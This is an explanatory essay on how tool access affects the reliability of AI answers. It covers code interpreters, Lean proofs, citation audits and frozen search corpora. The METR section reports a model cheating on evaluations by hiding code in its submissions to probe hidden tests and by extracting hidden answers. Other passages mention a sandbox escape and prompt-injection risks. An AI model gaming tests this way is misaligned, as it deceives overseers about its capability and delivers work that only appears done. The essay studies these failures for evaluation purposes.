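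A model with an interpreter tends to try many cases and treat the result as proof, a pattern Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call "tool-induced myopia". The program records which cases were tested, but not why the rest should behave the same way. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, so a program that tests those 40 values finds no exception. At n = 40, however, it equals 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

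The average effect on reasoning is modest and varies by model. The abstract's figure, that models without tools won up to 41.5% more often, comes from GPT-4.1-mini, whose tool-free solutions won 58.6% of comparisons against 41.4% for those written with tools. For o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the solutions written with tools won more often. The model that judged the comparisons was also one of the seven tested. The gap in reasoning quality widened with the number of times a model ran code, although harder problems may both require more runs and produce worse reasoning.

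The researchers read 70 solutions themselves and found the pattern in 54.3% of them. They had chosen these solutions because they looked suspicious on several measures, so the figure isn't an estimate of how common the pattern is overall.

The researchers tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. Telling it to treat program results only as hints improved its reasoning but lowered its accuracy from 27.0% to 25.1%, which removed most of the benefit of the interpreter. Training it on pairs of better and worse solutions improved its reasoning and raised its accuracy to 27.6%. Scores for the correctness of individual steps fell under both remedies, so neither fully repaired the reasoning.

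Someone who only needs the number benefits from a more accurate model, even if it found the number by brute force. When the solutions with and without tools are both correct, a student or engineer who needs to know why the answer holds may be better served by the one without tools.

### What a formal proof verifies

Mathematicians have a stronger check for arguments that must cover every case. They can write a statement and its proof in a formal language called Lean, where each step must follow from definitions, rules or earlier theorems. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step and rejects the proof if one doesn't follow. A Lean proof can therefore establish a claim for all even numbers, which an ordinary program can't do by testing a million of them.

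This makes proofs much easier to check. A person who trusts the kernel doesn't have to read the proof, however long it is, but only the statement and the definitions it uses. They also have to confirm that the proof doesn't rely on an extra axiom, which Lean allows an author to assume without proving. This matters most for research mathematics, where proofs are hard to verify without expert review, as OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges.

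But Lean checks the statement as written, which may not be what its author meant. Lean could verify that 2,000 × 1.12³ equals 2,809.856, and the answer about the credit card would still be wrong. Epoch AI, a research organization, faced this problem when it built a test from 68 unsolved mathematical questions. It took 50 formal statements from a Google project and had an AI system write the other 18. Those 18 passed an initial review, but Epoch AI warned that its staff weren't Lean experts and that errors might remain. If they do, a model could pass the test by proving a flawed statement that is much easier than the original problem.

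OpenAI's recent mathematics releases show the value and limits of formal proof. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI said some results without them could contain issues. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

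Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

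Lean would catch some of these problems and miss others. If a sign is wrong in the middle of a proof, a later step won't follow and Lean will reject the proof. If the wrong sign is in the statement, Lean may accept a correct proof of the wrong result. It also can't check whether a manuscript cites earlier work or whether the English summary matches the formal version.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but after only one day it is weak evidence of how many errors remain. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, OpenAI published about half the results without full verification. Experts need time to read hundreds of manuscripts and will probably concentrate on the famous problems.

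An earlier OpenAI release avoided the gap in coverage. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results from an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model, which formalized all ten arguments in Lean. Even so, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade. The criticism concerned where the ideas came from, which a formal proof doesn't record.

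Formalization also takes extra work. According to Mint, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about equations for fluid flow, and another 17 to formalize and verify it. More importantly, formalization requires an exactly stated question. A mathematician can state a theorem about prime numbers exactly, but the clinic manager must first decide which patients her question covers, and Lean can't check that decision.

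### When a model games the check

Automatic checks are most useful when nobody has time to inspect every answer, but when answers go uninspected, a model can pass the check without doing the task. For example, a programmer who asks for software that passes a set of tests may receive software that recognizes the tests and returns the expected results.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found so much of this in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it couldn't reliably estimate the model's ability (METR, 2026). METR gives models software tasks and records how long skilled people need for each one. It then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon. The suite, which METR expanded in January, has 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person at least eight hours (METR, 2026).

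METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

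The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each choice has a flaw. METR usually counts the attempts as failures, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which made the confidence interval enormous. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. METR judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly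 beyond the state of the art.

METR also cautions that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Lean is harder to game than a set of software tests. Tests cover only some inputs, so a program can pass them and fail on all the others, while Lean's kernel checks every step of a proof. To game Lean, a model would have to find a bug in the kernel, add an axiom unnoticed or prove an easier statement than the one intended. The last is the most realistic when the model writes the formal statement itself, and a person can guard against it by comparing that statement with the original question.

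Software tasks are seldom stated that precisely, so evaluators have to look at how the model got its result. An interpreter can run without a network connection, but the exploits METR found took place inside the test environment, so cutting off the web would not have prevented a model from reading an answer stored there. METR had access to the model's raw reasoning as well as its submissions. If it had relied on the automatic scores alone, its estimate would have been the one above 270 hours.

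## Whether citations let readers verify an answer

A reader can check a calculation by running the program again, but to check a factual claim, they have to open the cited source and compare it with the answer. A citation confirms the claim only if the source exists, is trustworthy and supports the claim, and someone reads it to make sure. A citation that fails any of these conditions can still look normal.

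Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor at the University of Quebec at Montreal, found the first two failures when he asked seven chatbots for the five most important news events in Quebec every day for a month. According to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*, the chatbots gave him 839 links. Only 311 led to an article, and 142 of those articles fully matched the chatbot's summary, so about one link in six fully supported the summary. Roy judged the matches himself and asked a single question about one province, so the rate may not hold for other uses.

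### Citation precision and citation recall

Researchers usually use two numbers to measure how well citations support an answer. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. Citation recall is the share of claims whose citations support them.

| Sentence | Sources cited | Sources that state it |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932. | A, B, C | A, B, C |
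| It is 300 meters long. | A | A, B |
| It cost twice its budget. | C | None |
| It closed for repairs in 1987. | None | A |
| It carries 40,000 cars a day. | None | None |

The answer contains five citations, and four of them are accurate, so precision is 4/5, or 80%. Only the first two of its five sentences have a citation that supports them, so recall is 2/5, or 40%. A reader who spot-checked a few links would probably think the answer was well supported, even though three sentences lack a supporting citation.

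Developers can raise either number without making the answer much better. Adding more citations that support the opening date would raise precision. Deleting the last two sentences would raise recall to 67% but leave the unsupported claim about the cost in place. Neither number measures whether a claim is true, since all three sources could have the wrong year.

In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang published the first large audit of this kind, covering search engines that use a language model to write their answers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites the audit's finding that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, a figure now mainly of historical interest.

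### Links that lead nowhere

Models can invent references even with retrieval, because some products seem to let them write the web address from memory instead of copying it from the search results. Rao and colleagues tested how often this goes wrong in ten OpenAI, Google and Anthropic systems, using about 23,000 links from their answers to 100 research questions. (The paper's abstract gives a total of 53,090 links, but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269.)

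Software requested each page and, when a request failed, looked up the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had once existed and the link had gone stale. Otherwise, the researchers counted the link as invented. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of links failed and 3.0% to 13.3% were counted as invented. Rao and colleagues call the second range a lower bound, but their method can also overstate the problem, since it counts a link to a real page as invented if the archive never saved that page.

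Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rates. Deep research agents search many times and write long reports, and this one gave an average of 113 links per question. The two agents tested invented 10.7% of their combined links, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary models with search. The comparison is weak evidence that longer research leads to more invented links, because most of the agents' links came from Gemini, and OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary models.

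For four of OpenAI's ordinary models, the archive had no copy of any failed link. This suggests that these addresses didn't come from search results, although each sample contained only 300 to 400 links.

In a second test, the researchers collected 168,021 links from answers that three newer models gave to experts' questions in 32 fields. The share of links that failed ranged from 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare, where readers might have more reason to check the sources.

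Rao and colleagues also wrote a short program called urlhealth, which tests a link in the same way and labels it live, dead, probably invented or unknown. They let the three models run it while writing, so that the models could replace bad links before finishing. On 435 questions, the rate of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The true improvement may be slightly smaller, because the paper's breakdown lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented, which is inconsistent with a failure rate of 0.6%. Paywalls and sites that block automated visits also left 10% to 20% of links unclassified, though most of those in a checked sample were fine.

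The correction needs a competent model. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, called urlhealth but kept proposing links it had already flagged, for up to 14 rounds. Even a competent model can replace an invented link with a working page on the same subject that doesn't support the claim, and urlhealth won't flag it.

### Citation errors without internet access

Nature's *Can researchers stop AI making up citations?* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong when it was offline. Akari Asai, a researcher at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, ran the test for the journal using ScholarQA-CS, a set of open-ended computer science questions that require a review of the literature. The 39% includes citations that GPT-5 muddled as well as ones it made up. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, got twice as many wrong.

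Nature reports an overall correctness score for GPT-5 with web access but no citation error rate, so we can't use the 39% to measure how much web access reduced citation errors. The score, which depends partly on how well citations support the answer, was 55% for GPT-5, 54% for human experts and 57% for OpenScholar, the institute's own system for literature reviews. The nearest comparison is Fan and colleagues' test, in which about 7% of claims about research papers had a faulty reference when newer models could search. The models, questions and grading all differed, but the gap between 39% and 7% is large enough to suggest that search prevents most faulty references.

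The research paper on OpenScholar also found that other language models made up 78% to 98% of the titles they cited, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*. When those models did cite a real paper, its abstract usually didn't support the claim, although the full text might sometimes have done so. OpenScholar, by contrast, draws on a corpus of 45 million scientific papers.

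### Whether the source supports the claim

In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues audited nine public search and deep research products for *DeepTRACE* (2025). They asked 303 questions, more than half on contested subjects (for example, why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels). They split each answer into statements, and a language model (GPT-5 by default) judged whether each listed source supported each statement.

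Their "citation accuracy" is the same as precision. They replaced recall with a count of the relevant statements that no listed source supports, whether or not the answer cites that source. In the bridge example, the count is two sentences out of five, because source A does mention the repairs in 1987. They also calculated "citation thoroughness", which is the number of accurate citations in the answer divided by the number of accurate citations it could have included. The sources support the bridge sentences in six places, and the answer cites four of them, so its thoroughness is 67%.

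| System | Citation accuracy | Statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 with ordinary search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

The abstract gives a citation accuracy range of 40–80%, which leaves out GPT-5 with ordinary search. The text also gives Gemini's figure as 40.3% instead of 50.3%.

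High citation precision doesn't ensure that readers can verify an answer. Nearly three-quarters of YouChat's citations were accurate, but nearly three-quarters of its relevant statements had no support in any source it listed. It listed an average of 57 sources per answer and left two-thirds of them uncited. A reader who sees a long list of sources may reasonably assume the system used them.

The exact figures may not be reliable. On 100 checks of support, the judging model's verdicts correlated with people's at 0.62, which the researchers call moderate. The researchers also left out about 15% of the pages because the software couldn't read them. Three of GPT-5 deep research's other scores are exactly 87.5%, which could be a coincidence or a mistake in the table.

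Rao and colleagues quote different figures from two other tests of deep research systems. On DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 doctoral-level research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%. On DRACO, a test published in 2026, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

These scores measure different things. DeepResearch Bench assumes that the cited pages can be retrieved, but when Rao and colleagues checked links from answers to the same tasks, up to 18.5% of a system's links failed. At that rate, if 90% of the working links were accurate, about 73% of all the system's citations would lead a reader to support. Many of DeepTRACE's questions were leading, which may encourage sweeping statements that are hard to source. DRACO scores citation quality as one aspect of a report, which isn't necessarily the same as counting accurate citations. The benchmarks also tested different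 systems and used different judges.

A drop from 94% to 65% between tests is therefore not evidence that citations got worse. Differences within one test are more informative. DeepTRACE used the same method on two versions of GPT-5 and measured citation accuracy of 79% in deep research mode and 31% with ordinary search. How a product searches and attaches citations evidently greatly affects citation accuracy, even when the underlying model has the same name.

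### How a claim changes in the retelling

Precision and recall don't measure whether an answer leaves out evidence. In DeepTRACE's test of deep research agents, 55% to 95% of answers to contested questions gave only one side, depending on the product. Such an answer could still have an accurate citation after every sentence.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied a subtler version of the problem. They call a claim smoothed if it combines several pieces of evidence, some of which support it at least in part, into a conclusion stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. For example, one system wrote that a technique for training models across institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of dissimilar data while "strictly preserving" privacy. The evidence showed that the technique eased both problems but eliminated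 neither.

To measure smoothing, the researchers extracted the main conclusions from each report and collected the full text of the cited documents. One model looked for passages that supported a conclusion, and another for passages that limited or contradicted it. The software grouped the passages by topic, such as all the findings on speed. A judging model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (a fundamentally misleading claim). The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading and 4 or more as severe.

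They tested seven systems on four sets of research questions. The table shows the results for the largest set.

| System | Score of 3 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST (open) | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

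Smoothing is partly a matter of opinion. Two people scored the same 73 claims and gave the same score to 58% of them. Of the claims the judging model scored 3 or higher, one of them gave only 62% a score that high. The individual rates are therefore rough, but Gemini's is so much higher than the others that the difference is probably real.

One likely cause is that the systems cite pages they haven't opened. Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and otherwise worked almost entirely from search snippets, as it did in Walters and colleagues' test of outdated facts. Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Researchers often put the limits of a finding in the body of a paper, so a search snippet may not include them.

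Singha Roy and colleagues tested this explanation by having both models write their reports again. In some runs, the models were given the full text of the documents they had originally cited, with web search turned off. In some, they were also told to match the strength of each claim to the evidence.

| Share of claims scoring 3 or more | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29.4% | 60.9% |
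| Web search and instructions | 25.7% | 44.2% |
| Full documents | 23.4% | 50.7% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12.1% | 25.1% |

Each remedy reduced smoothing a little by itself, and together they more than halved it. The remaining difficulty is mostly the amount of text to process, since the cited documents came to about 324,000 tokens for Sonnet 5 in a related test. That may be why search products rely so heavily on snippets.

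### Audits of news answers

News organizations have run their own audits, with people checking the answers. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, reported the Tow Center for Digital Journalism's test of eight chatbots with live search. The researchers gave each chatbot excerpts from 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. For every excerpt they chose, an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

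Even so, the chatbots generally gave incorrect or speculative answers when they should have declined. Paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. Some tools made up links or cited copies of an article on other sites. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company didn't guarantee a correct citation.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, carried out a larger audit with the BBC later that year, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public media organizations in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, and 20% had major inaccuracies.

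The four products differed so much in sourcing that the average describes none of them well. ASIS International reports that Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while every other product had them in less than 25%. It also reports that, on questions specific to the BBC, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in a February 2025 study to 37% in the EBU round. The journalists worked for organizations that compete with these products for readers, which may have made them stricter, but that wouldn't explain the gap between Gemini and the rest.

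Later audits suggest that the problems persist. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) describes a Polish replication, presented in January 2026, with similar results. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgment, subtly lending legitimacy to conspiracy theories. A reader who checked individual facts against their sources could easily miss that failure.

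### Whether the source deserves trust

A source can exist, support the claim and still be wrong, as planted web pages show. Tay (2025) points out in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that a real academic reference may also lead to a retracted paper or one from a paper mill, a business that mass-produces fake research.

Some sources are poor but not fraudulent. In Rao and colleagues' test with experts' questions, 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links led to Reddit, compared with less than 1% for each of the other two models. The researchers correctly counted those links as live, but an anonymous post is usually weak evidence for an answer about medicine.

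Commercial disputes can also affect which sources readers see. City AM's *ChatGPT sidelines BBC as AI news skews sources* covers a study by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, in which ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC in answers to news questions. ChatGPT cited the Guardian in 58% of its answers. The Guardian has licensing agreements with AI firms, and the BBC has threatened legal action over the use of its work. Checking every link to a reputable source like the Guardian would not reveal that the BBC was missing.

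### How often readers check

There is little evidence on whether readers check citations, but most of it suggests that few do. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. This figure is self-reported, and someone who clicks may only want to read more. The Institute for Public Policy Research warned that people are roughly half as likely to click through to a news site when a Google AI summary appears.

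Researchers have more reason to check citations, but many don't. Tay cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% copied references in BibTeX, a standard bibliography format, without checking them.

Even readers who click will miss most errors if they check only a few links. Suppose an answer makes ten cited claims, one of which its source doesn't support. A reader who opens two links at random has a 20% chance of checking the unsupported claim. If only a quarter of readers open any links, and they each open two, about 5% of all readers will find the error.

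Citations may also make people trust an answer without checking it, as the WebGPT team warned. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral, 2025) reports a large randomized experiment in which links and citations raised people's trust in AI answers even when the citations were wrong or invented. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey that links trust in AI answers to the news brands they cite. If people respond to a familiar name, they may trust a false claim attributed to a reputable newspaper that never made it.

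If retrieval halved the number of false answers, but the citations made readers twice as likely to act on each one, the harm from false answers would stay the same. These numbers are hypothetical, and nobody has measured how the two effects compare in practice.

### Auditors, editors and automatic checkers

Citations can help even readers who never check them, just as most people benefit from the few who check a newspaper's sources. Rao and colleagues could test 168,021 links, and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues could run about 80,000 checks of whether sources supported the answers, only because the products gave their sources. Both audits identified products that did much worse than others, which helps buyers choose and gives developers a reason to improve.

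References also leave evidence that people can find years later. Tay describes an automated audit that found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million in research papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from about 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. Nature (2026) describes how a researcher named Cabanac noticed a reference that resembled one of his own preprints but listed the wrong journal and an identifier that didn't lead to it. He couldn't have noticed this if the paper had given no reference. But these fabrications had already got past the papers' authors, so even when a reference can be checked, people may not check it in time.

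A made-up reference can also take longer to check than a real one. The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT generates 15% of the reference questions the library receives by email, and some of these cite documents that don't exist. Sarah Falls, who works at the library, says in Scientific American's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* that it is much harder for her staff to prove that a unique record doesn't exist.

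Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that a careful reader's main effort goes into working out which passage supports which sentence. They want developers to measure the effort an audit takes, as well as whether every claim has sound support and whether the report discloses conflicting evidence. Most audits count a link to a 40-page PDF as a citation, but the reader still has to find the supporting passage. WebGPT made this easier by storing the exact passage behind each reference.

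Automatic checkers could do some of this work on every answer before a user sees it. Testing whether a link works takes little computation and is fairly dependable. Testing whether a page supports a claim usually requires another language model, which is less dependable, but imperfect checks can still help. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave Luna and Sonnet 5 passages that supported or conflicted with the models' own claims and asked them to revise their reports, scores against expert-written criteria rose by 4.4 and 12.0 points. Revising without the passages raised scores by about one point or less.

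The comparison with newspapers is limited, though, because a newspaper can correct an article for everyone who reads it afterwards, while a chatbot writes a new answer for each user. An audit can improve the next version of the product, but it can't correct an answer that someone has already received and acted on.

Citations give the most protection where somebody has to check each answer before it is used. Rao and colleagues mention *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a court penalized a New York lawyer for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had made up. Judges and opposing lawyers routinely look up the cases in a brief, so the false citations exposed the fabrication. Nobody is responsible for looking up the source when someone at home asks a chatbot about a medicine.

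## How much outside connection the gains require

A judge can look up a cited case whether the model found it on the live web or in a stored law library. Other benefits of tools may not require a live connection either. Researchers can test this by replacing the web with stored documents and measuring how much accuracy remains.

### Five degrees of connection

"Tool access" covers very different arrangements. The table lists five, from the least connected to the most.

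| Connection | What it adds to reliability | Route to harm it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter with no network | Correct calculations | Exploiting the sandbox, or escaping through a flaw in it |
| Frozen corpus | Facts and sources up to the date of collection | False or malicious text collected with the rest |
| Stored copy of the web | Wider coverage and fresher facts | Queries reach the provider, and planted pages can enter with each update |
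| Live read-only browsing | The latest events, unstored pages, the current state of a service | Requests reach outside servers, and some sites act on a mere request |
| Sending data or changing outside systems | Little factual accuracy, but the model can confirm that an action worked | Messages, purchases, edits and attacks |

A code interpreter needs no network, so the first arrangement already provides the gains from running code. A sandbox that can download software packages, like the one OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026, is more connected than the first arrangement.

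With a frozen corpus, a developer can keep the documents and the search software on the same machine as the model, so queries never leave it. A provider's copy of the web covers more and gets updates, but the provider sees every query. Live browsing also sends requests to the sites themselves, even when the model, like WebGPT, has no command for submitting a form. The site can see which page the model requested, and a misled model could include private information in the request.

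Some products already default to the less connected options. OpenAI added internet access to the cloud version of Codex, its coding agent, in June 2025 but left it off by default. Willison (2025), in *Codex agent internet access*, quotes the company's warnings about prompt injection and the exfiltration of code or secrets. OpenAI's documentation says that Codex's web search uses an index maintained by the company unless the user chooses live results. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to prompt injection, but it still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. Users who give Codex full access to their computer get live search by default, which combines the riskiest settings.

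*Indexed Web Search* (2026) describes a third mode, added in June 2026, in which Codex can send live queries but open only pages that OpenAI's servers approve. ChatGPT has a similar restriction for some organizations, called "offline web search". OpenAI explains that in this mode ChatGPT can't retrieve a page that is missing from the company's index or cache, so the user has to supply the page or switch to live search. None of these documents reports how much accuracy is lost by relying on the stored index.

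### Research agents on a fixed collection

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built *BrowseComp-Plus*, a widely used test of research agents that search stored documents. They started from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 short-answer questions about obscure facts. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question and its answer and asked it to find web pages supporting every clue in the question. They dropped questions if o3 found no evidence or their software couldn't download a page. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the rest and looking for missing evidence, which left 830 questions.

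The researchers also needed misleading documents, or the search would have been too easy. GPT-4o broke each question into about seven simpler ones, and the researchers added pages Google returned for those. The final corpus has 100,195 documents. Each question has about six documents with evidence and 76 distractors.

Each agent could search any number of times, and every search returned the first 512 tokens of each of the five top-ranked results. The researchers compared BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an encoder that matches documents to the query by meaning.

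| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |

When the researchers put all the evidence documents for each question in the prompt, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. So the stored documents were sufficient for nearly every question, and most of GPT-4.1's errors came from not finding them. A developer can improve the search software without connecting the model to anything outside.

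Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, did this with a two-stage search. The first stage picks the 300 passages whose overall meaning best matches the query. The second compares individual tokens and scores each passage as

score = Σ_i max_j (h_i · v_j)

where h_i represents the i-th token of the query and v_j the j-th token of the passage. Each query token counts only its best match, so a passage scores well if it covers every part of the query somewhere. The software keeps up to ten passages and uses the same token scores to cut each one down to its most relevant stretch. The model can ask for more of the surrounding text.

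On BrowseComp-Plus, a research model with 30 billion parameters scored 4.6% without tools and 80.1% when it could search a frozen corpus. GPT-5.4 reached 94.9%. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports 72.1% for GPT-5.4 on the original BrowseComp with live web search. The two GPT-5.4 scores aren't a fair test of a frozen corpus against the web, because Chen and colleagues removed the questions they couldn't document and built the corpus around the answers to the rest, and the two papers used different search software.

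### Larger collections

Vuong and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia and on ClimbMix, a huge collection of web text that NVIDIA prepared for training language models. Neither collection was assembled around the questions. The table compares CORE with the weakest of the three search systems they tried.

| Collection | Documents | Questions | Weakest system | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
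| BrowseComp-Plus | 100,195 | 830 | 84.7% | 94.9% |
| Wikipedia | 6.1 million | 232 | 30.2% | 51.3% |
| ClimbMix | 553 million | 57 | 50.9% | 68.4% |

Missing documents can't easily explain the lower scores, because both larger tests include only questions whose evidence had been found in the collection. The results suggest that small corpora make research look easier than it is, though the questions differ between rows and 57 is a small number.

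In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) enlarged the ClimbMix test to 423 questions drawn from four existing sets. AI agents split each question into separate facts, searched ClimbMix for evidence of each one and looked for rival answers. A human reviewer then checked the result. The researchers ran GPT-6.1 Sol once with BM25 search and once closed-book.

| Source of questions | Questions | Closed-book | Frozen corpus |
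|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 80 | 52.5% | 85.0% |
| Total Recall QA (mostly counts and totals) | 68 | 86.8% | 94.1% |
| DeepSearchQA (mostly complete lists) | 71 | 70.4% | 90.1% |
| HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | 204 | 89.7% | 94.6% |

Across all four sets, Sol's failures fell from 89 questions to 34. When the researchers turned search off and supplied the evidence for those 34 directly, Sol answered 32 correctly. So a model with no live connection got most of the available gain from an ordinary search method and could have got nearly all of it from a perfect one.

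These results apply only to questions that the collection can answer. Of the 830 questions in BrowseComp-Plus, only 80 made it into CMASS, and the researchers had to edit more than half of those. Some of the others failed because ClimbMix lacked a detail such as a birth month. Others may have failed because BM25 missed the evidence, or because the rules required support for every clue, even those the answer didn't depend on. Even allowing for these possible misses and strict rules, 553 million documents evidently leave out many rare facts.

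### Closed professional collections

Legal research services search collections of real cases and statutes that their publishers maintain, and some advertised their AI tools as free of hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) tested these claims and found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 used as a general chatbot.

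A closed collection therefore kept some of the benefit of retrieval but didn't stop the model from misusing real documents. The study doesn't show whether the live web would have done better. In Fan and colleagues' later test, newer models with live search still had fabrication rates of about a third on legal cases. The two studies counted errors differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but nothing in them suggests that legal tools fail for lack of live access.

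### What only live access provides

The clearest loss is recent information. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions, each depending on a fact published in the 90 days before the test was built. It excludes major news, which a model might have picked up in late training. People who could search the web solved 31% of these questions and 30% of those in BrowseComp, so the new questions weren't harder for people. All 11 models scored below 2% without search and between 28.0% and 43.2% with live search. A corpus collected before those 90 days would not contain the deciding facts, so almost the whole gain would disappear.

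A recent copy of web pages could preserve much of the gain from search. In Walters and colleagues' test of recently changed facts, search greatly improved accuracy even though the results came from fixed lists. The models needed fresh pages but not live access to them. A copy would be useless only for questions about what happened after it was made.

Searching a copy that lacks the answer can be worse than not searching. *LiveBrowseComp* removed all the supporting documents from BrowseComp-Plus, left the distractors, and had six models search what remained. Without tools, the models had got an average of 26.1% of questions right in at least one of four attempts. With the depleted corpus, they got 6.2%. The distractors came from searches about the same questions, so this is a harsher test than an ordinary gap in coverage. The score also counts "I couldn't find it" as a failure.

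Interactive services can't be stored in the same way. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a test of agents that search the web, includes tasks such as checking whether a hotel has a room on a given date. A stored page can describe the hotel, but room availability depends on a database that changes with every booking.

Live access isn't always an advantage, however. *LiveWeb-IE* (2026) compared pages saved in the early 2010s with the same pages in November 2025, using only pages on which the information to extract hadn't changed. With GPT-4o, the average accuracy score of the standard extraction methods was about 15% lower on the live versions, and that of the VGS system was about 8% lower. The sample was only 100 pages from ten sites, but it shows that information can become harder to extract even when it hasn't changed. *DeepResearchGym* (2025), which lets research agents search two large stored crawls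 of the web, provides saved copies of pages partly because the originals may have changed or disappeared.

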